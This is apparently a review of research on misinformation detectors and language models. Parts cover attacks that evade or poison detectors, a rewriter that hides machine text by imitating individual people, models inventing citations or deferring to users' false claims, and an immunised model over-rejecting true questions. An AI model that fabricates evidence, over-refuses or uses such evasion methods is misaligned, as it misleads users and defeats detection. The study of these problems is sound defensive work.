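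Human evaluators judged that 98% of the revised articles kept their meaning. They may have applied a loose standard, since one published revision weakens the story. In the original, a celebrity's outburst "pushed Kim over the edge", while in the revision his behaviour "reportedly caused tension".

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RADAR*, retrained the detector and gave it access to outside evidence. Their generator changes facts in a genuine news article, such as a name, a number or an outcome. The false article keeps the tone of the original, so a detector that relies on style has few cues to use.

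Each of the five rounds has the following steps:

1. The generator writes 500 false articles.
2. The detector, based on DeBERTa, compares each article with three passages from a database of about 811,000 news articles.
3. A language model explains to the generator which words looked suspicious, why, and what to change.
4. The detector trains on the new false articles and 500 genuine ones, and the generator learns from its most successful attempts.

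Ma and colleagues compared this with training once on the same number of false articles and with training for five rounds against a generator that didn't improve. They repeated the comparison with three small generators, so the table gives ranges. The last two columns show results on false articles by GPT-5.3 Instant, a 2026 model not used in the training.

| AUROC | Benchmark, no evidence | Benchmark, with evidence | GPT-5.3, no evidence | GPT-5.3, with evidence |
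|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained once | 57–59% | 64–71% | 58–59% | 59–66% |
| Five rounds, fixed generator | 51–60% | 68–71% | 52–54% | 63–67% |
| RADAR | 60–68% | 74–76% | 60–61% | 69–70% |

Training against an improving generator instead of a fixed one made the detector better, including against an outside attacker, GPT-5.3. Against GPT-5.3, it added seven or eight points of AUROC when the detector had no retrieved evidence and three to six points when it did. Retrieved evidence added eight or nine points to RADAR's AUROC, but it made no difference when the passages had little in common with the article.

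An AUROC of 70% is still low. If the detector's scores for true and false articles follow two bell curves of equal width, a platform that wrongly flagged 10% of true articles would catch about 29% of the false ones. GPT-5.3 also wrote the same set of articles for all the detectors, so it didn't adapt to RADAR in particular.

### Forty weeks of changing news

A detector can become outdated even if nobody attacks it, because the subjects and events in the news change. Horne and colleagues measured this concept drift and then simulated attacks on the same data. They used 158,500 articles from 48 sites, published over 40 weeks in 2018. The sites were divided equally into mainstream, unreliable and hyperpartisan, and each article took the label of its site.

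The detector was a random forest, a large collection of simple decision rules that vote on each article. It used 197 features, such as punctuation, emotional words, reading difficulty and whether the site had a Wikipedia page. After training on the first two weeks, it classified the articles from every later week.

| Task | Features | AUROC at the start | AUROC at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable or mainstream | All | 94% | 87% |
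| Unreliable or mainstream | Style of the body text only | 94% | 74% |
| Hyperpartisan or mainstream | All | 87% | 83% |
| Hyperpartisan or mainstream | Style of the body text only | 83% | 78% |

Horne and colleagues concluded that content-based features age slowly. This is true of the full set, but for unreliable sites the style features alone lost 20 points in under ten months. Their explanation is that unreliable sites often report breaking news, while hyperpartisan sites mostly comment on it. Some other features, such as headline complexity, gave a weaker but steadier signal, and the detector was most stable when it combined all the features.

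The detector's performance was about as steady on sites it had never seen, though it started lower, at an average AUROC of 86% for unreliable news. Depending on which ten sites the researchers left out of training, AUROC ranged from about 40%, which is worse than guessing, to 100%.

Weekly retraining kept performance almost level, with a gain of as much as eight points by the end of the period. A detector retrained on only the last eight weeks of data did nearly as well as one retrained on all the data so far.

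Longer gaps cause more damage. Kishi and colleagues' detector lost 17 F1 points between one year's edition of a news collection and the next. More recent misinformation research, such as *Variety Is the Spice of Life* (2025), trains detectors on articles from one period and tests them on later ones, but there are few long-term records of a detector in use. In a neighbouring field, *DRIFT* (2026) examined detectors of web addresses generated by malicious software. Detectors trained on data from 2023 made few errors at first but got much worse within one or two years, so yearly retraining helped only briefly.

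### Mixing, poisoning and blocking

Horne and colleagues simulated three ways in which unreliable sites might attack the detector, all starting on 1 April.

In the mixing attack, the sites added sentences from mainstream articles to their own articles. The added text ranged from 10% to 150% of the length of the original article. A site could hide it from readers by making it the same colour as the background, as spammers did with their good words. A detector that never retrained got worse as more sites joined and copied more text. When a detector retrained weekly, its performance dropped sharply at first but recovered within weeks, even when the sites copied a lot.

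The researchers inferred that the retrained detector relied on features of unreliable writing, such as strong emotion, rather than on signs of good journalism. The spam filter by Fleshman and colleagues similarly ignored good words. The detector's recovery is weaker evidence about restyling, because mixing leaves the original sentences in place, whereas a language model can remove their emotional wording.

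In the poisoning attack, unreliable sites published ordinary news for one to eight weeks so that the detector would learn false associations, flag mainstream outlets and lose credibility. The detector wrongly flagged few mainstream articles. Most of its errors were accepting articles from the unreliable sites as mainstream, which was reasonable while those sites were publishing ordinary news. Its performance recovered almost as soon as the attack ended, and the sites had given up weeks of their own propaganda to carry it out.

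Blocking was the most effective attack and the easiest to carry out. A site prevented the detector's developers from collecting its articles, while readers continued to see and share them. The detector's performance held for eight weeks, then fell dramatically once it no longer retained any of the site's articles. Blocking by a single site could cause a large drop if that site was the most prolific in its group. Horne and colleagues suggest keeping older examples for longer, pausing retraining when data is missing, or adding other unreliable sites, but none of these would give the developers new examples from the blocked site.

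### Where new labels come from

Weekly retraining worked in this study because the developers already knew which sites were unreliable and could label each article by its source, without waiting for anyone to check the story. When those sites changed their writing, the new style entered the training data under the correct label within a week.

A new anonymous site has no label to pass on, and neither does a false story that first appears in posts by ordinary users, so someone has to notice and investigate it. The detector may recognise a new site whose articles resemble those of the old ones, but it most needs a fresh label when a site has adopted a new disguise. The study's scores also measure how well the detector recognised types of site, not how well it recognised falsehoods.

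The delay matters because attackers can also change disguises. Suppose a group of sites adopts a new disguise every ten weeks, and each one works until the detector has been retrained on it. If retraining takes three weeks, the sites evade detection 30% of the time. If it takes eight weeks because fact-checkers have to supply the labels, they evade detection 80% of the time. If the sites change disguises every three weeks, they always evade even the faster detector.

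Restyled copies partly make up for the shortage. A copy keeps the label of the original article as long as the rewriting preserves the facts, so developers can produce thousands of labelled disguises before any attacker uses them. But the copies repeat old claims, so they can prepare a detector for a new tone but not for the subject of the next false story. Developers still have to keep retraining on both new data and attacks. *REPLICANT* (2026), a study of malware detectors, found that updating a detector for new data alone left it open to attack, while training it against attacks alone did little to keep it up to date.

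## Do language models fine-tuned on labelled falsehoods judge the claim or the wording?

Unlike a detector, which only has to sort texts, a chat assistant has to respond to people who believe a false claim, ask about it or want help spreading it. Immunisation, or fine-tuning on false claims paired with corrections, is meant to prepare the assistant for this by teaching it how misinformation is written. But if the model learned only that, an attacker could fool it by rewording the claim, just as they could fool a detector that relies on style.

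### What goes into the training

The idea comes from psychology, where experiments since the 1960s have found that people resist persuasion better after encountering a weakened version of it. Raza and colleagues describe four choices developers have to make when applying the idea to a model.

Developers have to choose the dose, or share of false claims in the training text. A very small dose has no effect, while a very large one might teach the model to produce misinformation. Developers also have to decide how to label the claims as false. They have to quarantine the claims by storing them apart from other data, with a record of where each came from, so that no system can retrieve one as a fact. Finally, the claims should cover many subjects, languages and ways of misleading people.

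New false stories would require "booster" training. Raza and colleagues leave open how often it would be needed and whether a small update would be enough. Since each booster needs checked claims and corrections, it would face the same delay as a detector that depends on fact-checkers' labels.

The labels matter because a model trained on unlabelled falsehoods can learn to treat them as true. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 invented documents that presented a false statement as true, for instance that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F. The model then used the statement in related tasks and often defended it when another model argued against it. The method worked less well for statements that contradict basic knowledge, such as a false law of gravity.

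### Results on four small models

Raza and colleagues collected 1,611 false claims about politics, health and science from fact-checkers. They mixed these with 30,609 truthful question-and-answer pairs from SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages, so the false claims made up 5% of the combined set. The four models date from 2023 and 2024.

They then tested the models on 200 other false claims and on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions.

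| Model | False claims rejected, before | After | TruthfulQA accuracy, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 41.5% | 68.0% | 38.2% | 47.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | 43.0% | 74.5% | 35.1% | 48.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 47.5% | 79.0% | 42.3% | 55.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 51.0% | 82.5% | 44.7% | 58.2% |
| **Average** | **45.8%** | **76.0%** | **40.1%** | **52.5%** |

Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell by only half a point on average. With Mistral 7B, Raza and colleagues also varied the dose:

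| Dose | False claims rejected | TruthfulQA accuracy | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5% | 42.3% | 58.4% |
| 2% | 64.5% | 47.8% | 58.2% |
| 5% | 79.0% | 55.8% | 57.9% |
| 10% | 83.5% | 57.2% | 57.1% |
| 20% | 85.0% | 56.8% | 55.2% |

Most of the benefit came from the first 5%. Raising the dose from 10% to 20% led the model to reject only three more of the 200 claims and lowered its MMLU score by 1.9 points. The recommended dose is therefore 5–10%.

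In another test, Raza and colleagues trained a model only on health claims. It then rejected 84.2% of unseen false claims about health, 68.5% of those about science and 61.8% of those about politics. They take this as a sign that the model learned patterns that carry over between subjects, but they do not report how many political claims it rejected before training. The four original models rejected between 42% and 51% of the mixed claims. If political claims were typical of that mix, health training raised the rejection rate for political claims by about 11 to 20 points.

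### Every claim in the test was false

A model that called every claim false would get a perfect rejection score, because none of the 200 test claims was true. The training data could easily teach this habit, since every fact-checked claim in it was false and all the truthful material was questions and answers about Wikipedia passages. Detectors trained on ISOT could take a similar shortcut, because all the truthful articles in that dataset came from Reuters.

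The other two tests do not rule this out. TruthfulQA concentrates on misconceptions, so a model can score higher by becoming more suspicious in general. In a multiple-choice test like MMLU, the model must pick an answer and has little opportunity to reject a true statement.

Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) show an extreme case of this habit in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B, a 2024 model, on cancer questions with false presuppositions, which are false claims that a question takes for granted. For example, "Why did NASA stage the Moon landing?" assumes that NASA staged it. The sound questions in the training data came from a separate collection of science questions, so every cancer question the model saw during training had a false presupposition.

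They also tried an automatic search for better instructions on Gemini 3 Flash, a newer and larger model. One search used only flawed questions, and the other used both flawed and sound ones. The table shows the results for 100 cancer questions of each kind when the models had no outside evidence.

| Model | False presuppositions corrected | Sound questions answered normally |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, original | 1% | 100% |
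| Qwen2.5 7B, fine-tuned | 89% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, plain instructions | 29% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, tuned on flawed questions only | 97% | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, tuned on both kinds | 50% | 97% |

After fine-tuning, Qwen challenged every sound question about cancer, apparently because it had learned to object to the subject. This behaviour would have scored very well on a test that contains only falsehoods, like the one by Raza and colleagues.

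When Wang and colleagues took both kinds of question from the same Reddit forum, the shortcut disappeared and training no longer helped. Qwen corrected 24% of false presuppositions before training and 19% after. The forum covers many subjects, so its questions may also be harder to learn from.

Wang and colleagues found false presuppositions in about 13% of 100 real questions people had asked chatbots. If the rate were the same for cancer questions, Gemini with plain instructions would handle 91% of them properly. Tuning it on flawed questions alone would reduce this to 34%, while tuning it on both flawed and sound questions would leave it at 91%. False presuppositions may be more common in medical questions, which would make correcting them more valuable.

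Immunised models may be less indiscriminate than the fine-tuned Qwen, because their training covered several subjects and used statements instead of questions. But nobody seems to have checked how many true claims they reject.

### Honest writers use the same patterns

Each of the six patterns that Raza and colleagues list has an honest counterpart with similar wording:

| Pattern | In misinformation | In an honest text |
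|---|---|---|
| Hedged assertion | Some experts believe the Moon landing was staged | Some experts believe the drug may also help children |
| False presupposition | When did the government admit the cover-up? | When did Volkswagen admit cheating on emissions tests? |
| Citation fabrication | According to a Stanford study (which does not exist) | According to a Stanford study (which exists) |
| Emotive amplification | The SHOCKING truth about vaccines | The shocking death toll of the 1918 flu |
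| False balance | Most scientists say the climate is warming, but others disagree | Most physicists accept dark matter, but others propose a new law of gravity |
| Temporal manipulation | Shortly after the vaccine rollout, deaths increased | Shortly after the measles vaccine rollout, cases fell |

This problem particularly affects science writing. A careful account of a small drug trial will hedge its conclusion, cite a university and mention researchers who disagree. Rashkin and colleagues found hedging almost as common in trusted news as in unreliable news, so a model that treated hedging as a sign of unreliability would make many mistakes.

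A model cannot judge two of the patterns from the wording alone and has to know the facts or look them up. A reference to an invented Stanford study can be identical to a reference to a real one, and the Volkswagen question is sound only because the company did admit it.

Raza and colleagues target patterns because no training set can cover every false claim. This explains why patterns would be useful, but not how the model would tell the two columns of the table apart. They also warn about over-refusal. For example, a model trained heavily on health falsehoods might refuse to discuss vaccines even with a teacher preparing a lesson. They did not measure how often this happens.

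They also did not measure which patterns the models had learned. They call for collections in which each claim is tagged with its patterns, but do not break down their own results this way. Their test had no adaptive attacker, who could start by dropping all six patterns and writing "NASA filmed the Moon landing in a studio", a sentence that a model needs some knowledge of the Moon landing to reject.

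### Medical falsehoods in three settings

Some of the most widely reported evidence that models respond to wording comes from a 2026 study in *The Lancet Digital Health*, in which Mahmud Omar and colleagues gave language models false medical claims in several forms. The study used 20 models and 3.4 million prompts in total, according to text from *The Lancet* reprinted in University of Nebraska Medical Center's *Large language models and misinformation*. The press release from the researchers' hospital, Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, gives figures of nine models and more than a million prompts.

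*Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* used claims from three sources. Two physicians took real hospital discharge notes and added one false recommendation to each. Physicians also picked 140 examples of misinformation from online forums and checked a set of invented patient cases. Each claim appeared once with a neutral prompt and again with ten kinds of fallacious argument, such as an appeal to popularity.

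| Claims and framing | False claims accepted |
|---|---|
| All claims, neutral prompt | 32% |
| Discharge notes, neutral prompt | 46% |
| Reddit posts, neutral prompt | 9% |
| All claims, endorsed by a senior clinician | 35% |
| All claims, warning of grave consequences if ignored | 34% |
| All claims, said to have many supporters | about 12% |

Most of the fallacious arguments either lowered acceptance or made little difference. Eyal Klang, one of the study's senior authors, concluded in the press release that what matters to these models is "less whether a claim is correct than how it is written". The comparison between discharge notes and Reddit posts cannot establish this, because the claims were different. Physicians invented the false recommendations in the notes, such as cold milk for a patient with a bleeding oesophagus, while the Reddit claims were rumours already in circulation,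 including one about the rectal use of garlic. Science-Based Medicine wrongly describes them as the same claims in different formats. Models may have been trained on refutations of popular rumours, and they may also be less likely to detect a false sentence in a long and otherwise accurate note.

The ten arguments test wording better because the claim stays the same, but the prompts may differ in more than the argument. In the examples that Science-Based Medicine quotes, the neutral prompt asks whether a recommendation contains anything incorrect, while the prompt with the senior clinician asks whether the model considers the statement correct. That difference could account for a three-point effect.

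The study also contained no true claims for comparison. Telling the models that many people supported a claim lowered acceptance by about 20 points, but it might have lowered acceptance of good medical advice just as much. There is some reason to suspect this, since the models found fallacies in up to 62% of the neutral prompts. Dennstädt points out in *Medical False Statements* that one medical model accepted no false claims only because it refused to answer almost everything.

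These results give an attacker little practical help. Leaving out the appeal to popularity would restore acceptance to 32%, and the best of the ten arguments raised it only three points above that. The choice of model mattered much more. GPT-4o, from 2024, accepted 10.6% of the false claims, while Gemma 3 4B accepted more than 60%. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, a measure of size, accepted over 45% on average, and those with more than 30 billion usually accepted less than 25%. All four models that Raza and colleagues immunised are in the smaller group, so their gains may not carry over to larger models, which have less room to improve.

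In a commentary published with the study, quoted in HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren't immune to medical misinformation*, the psychologists Sander van der Linden and Yara Kyrychenko propose a different kind of immunisation. They suggest fine-tuning a model on false health claims while instructing it to produce misinformation. The model should then associate the falsehoods with that instruction, and be more truthful when developers replace it with one to be helpful. They did not test this on health claims.

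### When the user sounds certain

Experiments that use both true and false claims are more informative. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) collected about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge. They turned each claim into five requests, ranging from a neutral question to a demand for an article with citations supporting the claim. They also compared reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering, with models that don't.

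The table shows how often models from 2025 agreed with true claims and disagreed with false ones, averaged over the five requests. For GPT-5 Mini, "without reasoning" means its lowest reasoning setting.

| Model | True claims, without reasoning | True claims, with reasoning | False claims, without reasoning | False claims, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 77% | 70% | 55% | 67% |
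| GPT-5 Mini | 74% | 74% | 63% | 68% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70% | 83% | 72% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 86% | 69% | 74% |

With reasoning, Qwen rejected many more false claims but also accepted fewer true ones, so its apparent improvement came largely from rejecting more claims, whether true or false. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved mainly on true claims, which a test containing only false claims would not have shown.

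Models agreed with a claim more often when the request presupposed it more strongly, whether the claim was true or false. At the strongest level, models with reasoning failed to challenge 37–70% of the false claims. The effect reflects more than wording, because the two strongest requests ask for a text supporting the claim, and a model may be following that instruction. *When Helpfulness Backfires* found that models do not reliably resist requests for medical misinformation even when they have the knowledge to recognise the error.

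Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 responses from two of the models, all of which supported a false claim. In 57% of the responses, the model expressed uncertainty while reasoning. In about 12%, it invented evidence, nearly always because the user demanded evidence-based writing. In these cases, the model itself produced one of the six patterns, the fabricated citation.

In these two studies, models were more likely to accept a claim when the user treated it as settled and less likely when it was said to have many supporters. Anyone training a model to distrust certain wording would have to account for such differences, and the most persuasive wording may vary from model to model.

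### Small changes in presentation

*How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) tested how well 11 open models verified scientific claims after researchers rewrote the claims with a language model or inserted single words into them. Cautious wording, even a single word, shifted the models' probabilities in a consistent direction, although their accuracy stayed about the same. This shift does not matter for clear cases, but an adaptive attacker could exploit it when a false claim is already close to the decision threshold.

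Presentation has a much larger effect when a model knows nothing about the subject. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026), models judged 80 false claims about invented people, sometimes with supporting reports from invented news outlets. Without a report, no model accepted more than 1% of the claims. Gemini Pro accepted 76% of the claims when three outlets ran identical reports, and 100% when the three reports were worded differently. Llama 3.2 accepted fewer claims when the wording differed, 34% compared with 71% for identical reports.

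The models accepted true and false claims about the invented people at nearly the same rates. That is reasonable, because they had only the reports to go on. It also shows how an attacker could make a new claim look confirmed by planting several reworded reports in a model's search results. Immunisation offers no obvious protection, since reports in plain news style need not contain any of the six patterns.

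### Separating the claim from the wording

To find out what an immunised model has learned, researchers would have to give it the same true and false claims, in the same styles, before and after training. Suppose half of the false claims in a test use one of the six patterns and half use plain wording. The invented figures below show three ways a model's average rejection rate for false claims could rise from 46% to 76%.

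| Claims rejected | False, with pattern | False, plain | True, with pattern | True, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46% | 46% | 10% | 10% |
| Learned more about which claims are false | 76% | 76% | 10% | 10% |
| Learned to distrust the patterns | 96% | 56% | 60% | 20% |
| Learned to reject more of everything | 76% | 76% | 40% | 40% |

The published test corresponds to an average of the first two columns, where all three trained models score the same. The difference shows up on the true claims. Before training, the model rejects false claims 36 points more often than true ones in the same style. This gap grows to 66 points only in the model that learned more about the claims. It stays at 36 points in the other two because their rejection of true claims rises as much as their rejection of false ones.

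Much of the material for such an experiment exists. *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) restated 191,817 claims in five framings, including emotional and sensationalist ones, and used a language model to check that each version still made the same assertion. About 3% of the authoritative versions failed the check, compared with 19% of those that appealed to a consensus. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) varies the grammatical form of statements, the evidence the speaker mentions, how certain the speaker sounds, and the tone.

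The check on meaning is essential because wording can convey a false claim by itself. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) studied a misleading claim about arson arrests during the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. They trained models on texts that varied the number and the wording separately. Misleading wording led the models to assert that police had arrested people for arson, even when the training text gave the number as 24 rather than the inflated figure. A rewrite that keeps every number can therefore still change what readers or models take the text to mean.

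A useful experiment would train two versions of each model, one on the original mixture and the other on that mixture plus an equal number of true claims that use the six patterns, labelled as true. If the second version rejected fewer true claims and still caught the false ones, the fault would lie in the training data and developers could correct it. The results for Gemini 3 Flash give some reason for optimism, although including sound questions in that case also lost most of the gain on flawed ones.

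The claims should include some that are likely to be familiar to the models and some that are too recent or obscure to be familiar. The best response to an unfamiliar claim is usually to say that evidence is missing, and a well-trained model would say this about both true and false versions. If a model without access to evidence began rejecting more unfamiliar false claims, that would be a warning sign, because it would have little besides the wording to judge by.

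Testing a model with direct questions is also not enough. Tian and Rizoiu implanted false answers in eight models and then had them play a game that depended on the same facts. The models chose the false answer in 96–100% of direct questions, but the implanted answers affected only 2–14% more of their choices in the game than truthful training did. In other cases, a model seemed to have kept the correct fact when questioned directly but still leaned towards the false answer in the game. An immunised model might likewise reject a claim when asked about it but repeat it when summarising a document.

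The experiment would take little computing time. With 200 true and 200 false claims, each written in seven styles, each model would judge 2,800 texts, and Raza and colleagues immunised a model in about two hours on a single processor. Most of the effort would go into having people check the rewritten claims.

In the last part of the test, an attacker would see the model's answers and could revise each rejected claim, perhaps up to 50 times as in the TREPAT experiments. A revision would count only if people agreed that it still made the same false claim. The same attacker should also try the original model. If 70% of the false claims eventually got past both models, immunisation would protect only against people who make no effort to evade it. It would be more encouraging if clearly fewer got past the immunised model, provided that it still accepted true claims in the attacker's wording.

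## Can an adversary erase every trace of style?

Most attacks on misinformation detectors have used fixed rewrites or small programs, so it is unclear how well a determined attacker with a good language model could avoid detection. Researchers have gone much further in a related task, detecting machine-written text, where they have trained generators directly against detectors. Labels for that task are also easy to get, because researchers know which texts a model wrote and don't have to check any facts.

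### A machine can write the truth

Whether a machine wrote a text and whether the text is true are separate questions. Zhou and Zhan (2026) point out in *CrisisFake* that a person can post a false rumour, a language model can accurately restate an official warning, and a disaster victim may use a model to correct the grammar of a genuine message.

Early research often merged the two questions. In 2019 a team led by Rowan Zellers presented Grover, a language model that was trained on news and could write entire articles, together with a detector for "neural fake news". But as Su, Cardie and Nakov (2023) observe in *Adapting Fake News Detection to the Era of Large Language Models*, the test was whether a machine or a person had written each article, so everything from the machine counted as fake.

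Schuster, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*, used Grover's detector to test the two questions separately. In one experiment, Grover answered questions about CNN articles in a single sentence, and annotators marked each answer as true or false. In another, a program inverted statements in New York Times articles by adding or removing words such as "not". The researchers retrained the detector on examples of each task:

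| Question | Material | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Machine or human? | Whole texts | 94% |
| Machine or human? | News articles, some ending in one machine-written sentence | 95% |
| Machine or human? | One-sentence answers | 83% |
| True or false? | One-sentence answers, all by Grover | 71% |
| True or false? | News articles, some with ten changed statements | 65% |
| True or false? | News articles, some with two changed statements | 53% |

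The detector could find one machine-written sentence in a long human article, but it did little better than guessing when two statements in an article had been reversed. Its 71% score is partly due to length, since false answers tended to be longer. On short false answers, its accuracy was 62%. A volunteer who judged the same answers without help had an F1 of 68, compared with the detector's 71, and a second volunteer who could look things up reached 84.

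Some of the reversals were flawed. When people judged the articles with two changes, they missed 41% of the altered ones, and in four out of ten of their errors the added "not" hadn't changed the meaning. Still, Schuster and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for the overall pattern, which is that people may write differently when they lie, but a language model produces true and false sentences in the same way. Their models date from 2019, but the RADAR experiments of 2026 support this explanation, since detectors without outside evidence did little better than guessing on a current model's false articles.

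### When honest newsrooms use language models

A detector that has learned to recognise machine-written text will also flag accurate articles that a machine helped to write. In *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models*, Su, Zhuo and colleagues (2023) trained ten detectors on celebrity news. People wrote all of the true articles and half of the false ones, and ChatGPT wrote the rest.

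A RoBERTa detector accepted 81% of the true articles written by people and caught nearly all of the false ones written by ChatGPT. But it accepted only 24% of the true articles that ChatGPT had paraphrased, while the other nine detectors accepted between 31% and 58%. Adding paraphrased true articles to the training data raised the share of such articles that RoBERTa accepted to 91%. It also raised the share of false articles by people that RoBERTa caught from 78% to 84%.

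The follow-up by Su, Cardie and Nakov varied who had written the training articles. These are their results for RoBERTa:

| True articles in training | False articles in training | Effect on the detector |
|---|---|---|
| All human | All human | Fairly balanced accuracy on all kinds of article |
| Half machine | All human | Caught 80% of human falsehoods, 20% of machine ones |
| Half machine | All machine | Caught 26% of human falsehoods |
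| All machine | All human | Caught 4% of machine falsehoods |
| All machine | One third machine | Caught 98% of machine falsehoods |

An attacker could fool the detector in the fourth row just by running a false story through a language model, because that detector had learned to treat machine writing as a sign of truth. The study recommends training only on human-written articles when nobody knows how much of the incoming news is machine-written.

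Differences in training data may also explain why studies disagree about which falsehoods are harder to catch. In *Fake News Detection After LLM Laundering* (2025), all 17 detectors did better on human-written false claims about COVID-19 than on paraphrased ones. But on the LIAR collection of political statements, BERT and several other detectors had more trouble with the human-written claims.

Many texts have both a human and a machine author. *Almost AI, Almost Human* (2025) found that detectors labelled 46% of human texts as machine-generated after Llama 2 7B polished them, and 23% after DeepSeek-V3 did. Readers could not reliably distinguish machine-written news from human-written news in *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), which collected 2,318 judgments from 1,054 people.

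### Commercial detectors in 2026

The best detectors are very good at recognising machine text that nobody has tried to disguise. The research group Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of three commercial detectors on passages of about 500 words. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote some passages from a simple request and others after reading five passages by a particular author.

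| Detector | Human passages flagged | Plain machine passages missed | Imitations missed | Scientific imitations missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 0% | 10% | 25% |
| GPTZero | 0% | 1% | 11% | 24% |
| Originality.ai | 4% | 0% | 18% | 29% |

The imitators had no access to the detectors, so these figures are for an attacker who makes one attempt and gets no feedback. Only 1–5% of the fiction imitations got past the detectors. Scientific prose may be easier to imitate because its conventions leave less room for personal habits.

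Short texts are much harder to classify. Zhou and Zhan tested 14 detector set-ups on short social media posts about disasters, and AUROC ranged from 40% to 52%. Another detector, retrained on disaster posts, reached 73% when separating original human posts from factual machine-written ones. But a simple classifier using only seven features, such as hashtags, punctuation and length, reached 78% on the same posts. When the researchers evened out such differences, the retrained detector fell to 59%.

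### Measuring style as a position in space

Lists of features like these are easy to read and therefore easy to attack. A style representation is harder to inspect. It is a neural network that turns a text into a long list of numbers, or vector, so that texts by the same author end up pointing in similar directions. The usual measure of similarity between two vectors u and v is the cosine of the angle between them:

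similarity = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

With only two numbers per text, the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) have a similarity of zero. Real representations use hundreds of numbers. LUAR, a common one, uses 512.

The network is trained on posts by a great many people, mostly from the forum Reddit. Training moves its representations of texts by the same person closer together, even if the texts are about different subjects, and moves those of texts by different people apart. Nobody specifies which writing habits it should use. Although it is trained on human authors, it also separates language models' texts from people's, because each model has its own habits.

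### Training a generator against one detector

Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2026), in *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints*, tested whether a generator can unlearn its stylistic habits. They had three open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters write pairs of Reddit comments, then trained each model to favour the kind of comment that a detector rated more human in each pair.

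The researchers compared four detectors. FastDetectGPT and Binoculars measure how predictable a text is to a language model. StyleDetect compares a text's style vector with those of 100 examples from the original, untrained generator. SemDetect does the same with vectors that represent meaning. The table shows AUROC, with machine-written comments as the positive examples.

| Generator's training | FastDetectGPT | Binoculars | SemDetect | StyleDetect |
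|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 66% | 67% | 97% |
| Against FastDetectGPT | 35% | 34% | 66% | 96% |
| Against StyleDetect | 65% | 66% | 64% | 96% |

Training the generator to evade FastDetectGPT also defeated Binoculars, which relies on similar cues, but barely affected StyleDetect. FastDetectGPT's AUROC was 35% after this training, which is worse than guessing, because it now tended to rate the machine's comments as more human than the real ones. The generator had overshot the human range, so a defender who knew about the attack could reverse the detector's verdicts and raise the AUROC to 65%.

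Training directly against StyleDetect lowered its score by only one point. Rivera Soto and colleagues argue that there is no general human style to aim for, because every person writes differently. A generator trained only to sound less like a machine therefore doesn't sound like any particular person.

StyleDetect had 100 examples to work from, an advantage the first two detectors lacked. The examples alone do not explain its success, since SemDetect had them too and scored only two points higher than FastDetectGPT before the attack. The examples also don't have to come from the generator being detected. In a separate test with a stricter score, examples from a different generator gave scores of 75–91%, compared with 81–92% for examples from the same one.

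Existing programs for changing style did slightly better against StyleDetect, but they made the text easier for Binoculars to detect. One program, TinyStyler, reduced StyleDetect's AUROC from 98% to 87%, but the new traces it left raised Binoculars' AUROC from 79% to 92%. A platform that ran both detectors would have had a good chance of catching the text whether or not it had been rewritten.

### Imitating one person at a time

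Rivera Soto and colleagues then built an attack that pursues both goals at once. They trained a rewriter to turn machine paraphrases of Reddit comments back into the original comments, given other samples of each commenter's writing. A second stage of training favoured versions that a detector of the rewriter's own output classified as human. The rewriter disguises a machine-written text by imitating one particular person.

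This defeated all nine detectors in the study, including StyleDetect, when they had only a single text to judge. Detection recovered when they could combine several texts from the same source. The next table shows the best detector's score on blog posts by newer generators, including Qwen3 14B. The score is a form of AUROC that considers only thresholds at which the detector wrongly flags at most 1% of human sources, and guessing still gives about 50%.

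| Blog posts pooled | Not disguised | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 59% |
| 5 | 100% | 87% |
| 10 | 100% | 98% |
| 25 | 100% | 100% |

Other kinds of text required more samples to detect. With ten texts pooled, the best detector reached 68% on Reddit comments and 62% on Amazon reviews, which are shorter than the blog posts. In a test with older generators, rewritten Reddit comments remained hard to detect in pools of up to about 50, whereas five were enough to detect a model trained only against FastDetectGPT.

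Pooling works because chance variation averages out while a consistent difference remains. Suppose that the detector's scores for human and machine texts follow two bell curves of equal width, and that the averages are d standard deviations apart. If the detector averages the scores of n independent texts, then

AUROC = Φ(d√n / √2)

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. A detector with an AUROC of 60% on one text would reach 71% with five texts, 79% with ten, 90% with 25 and 99% with 100. The attacker therefore has to remove the difference almost completely, since even a small remainder becomes visible in a large enough sample.

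A single long article can serve as a sample too. Rivera Soto and colleagues had the rewriter disguise 250 essays. When the rewriter processed each essay whole, the best detector scored 79% from one paragraph and 100% from three. When it processed each paragraph separately, in lengths closer to the short texts it had trained on, the detector scored 53% from one paragraph and 74% from five.

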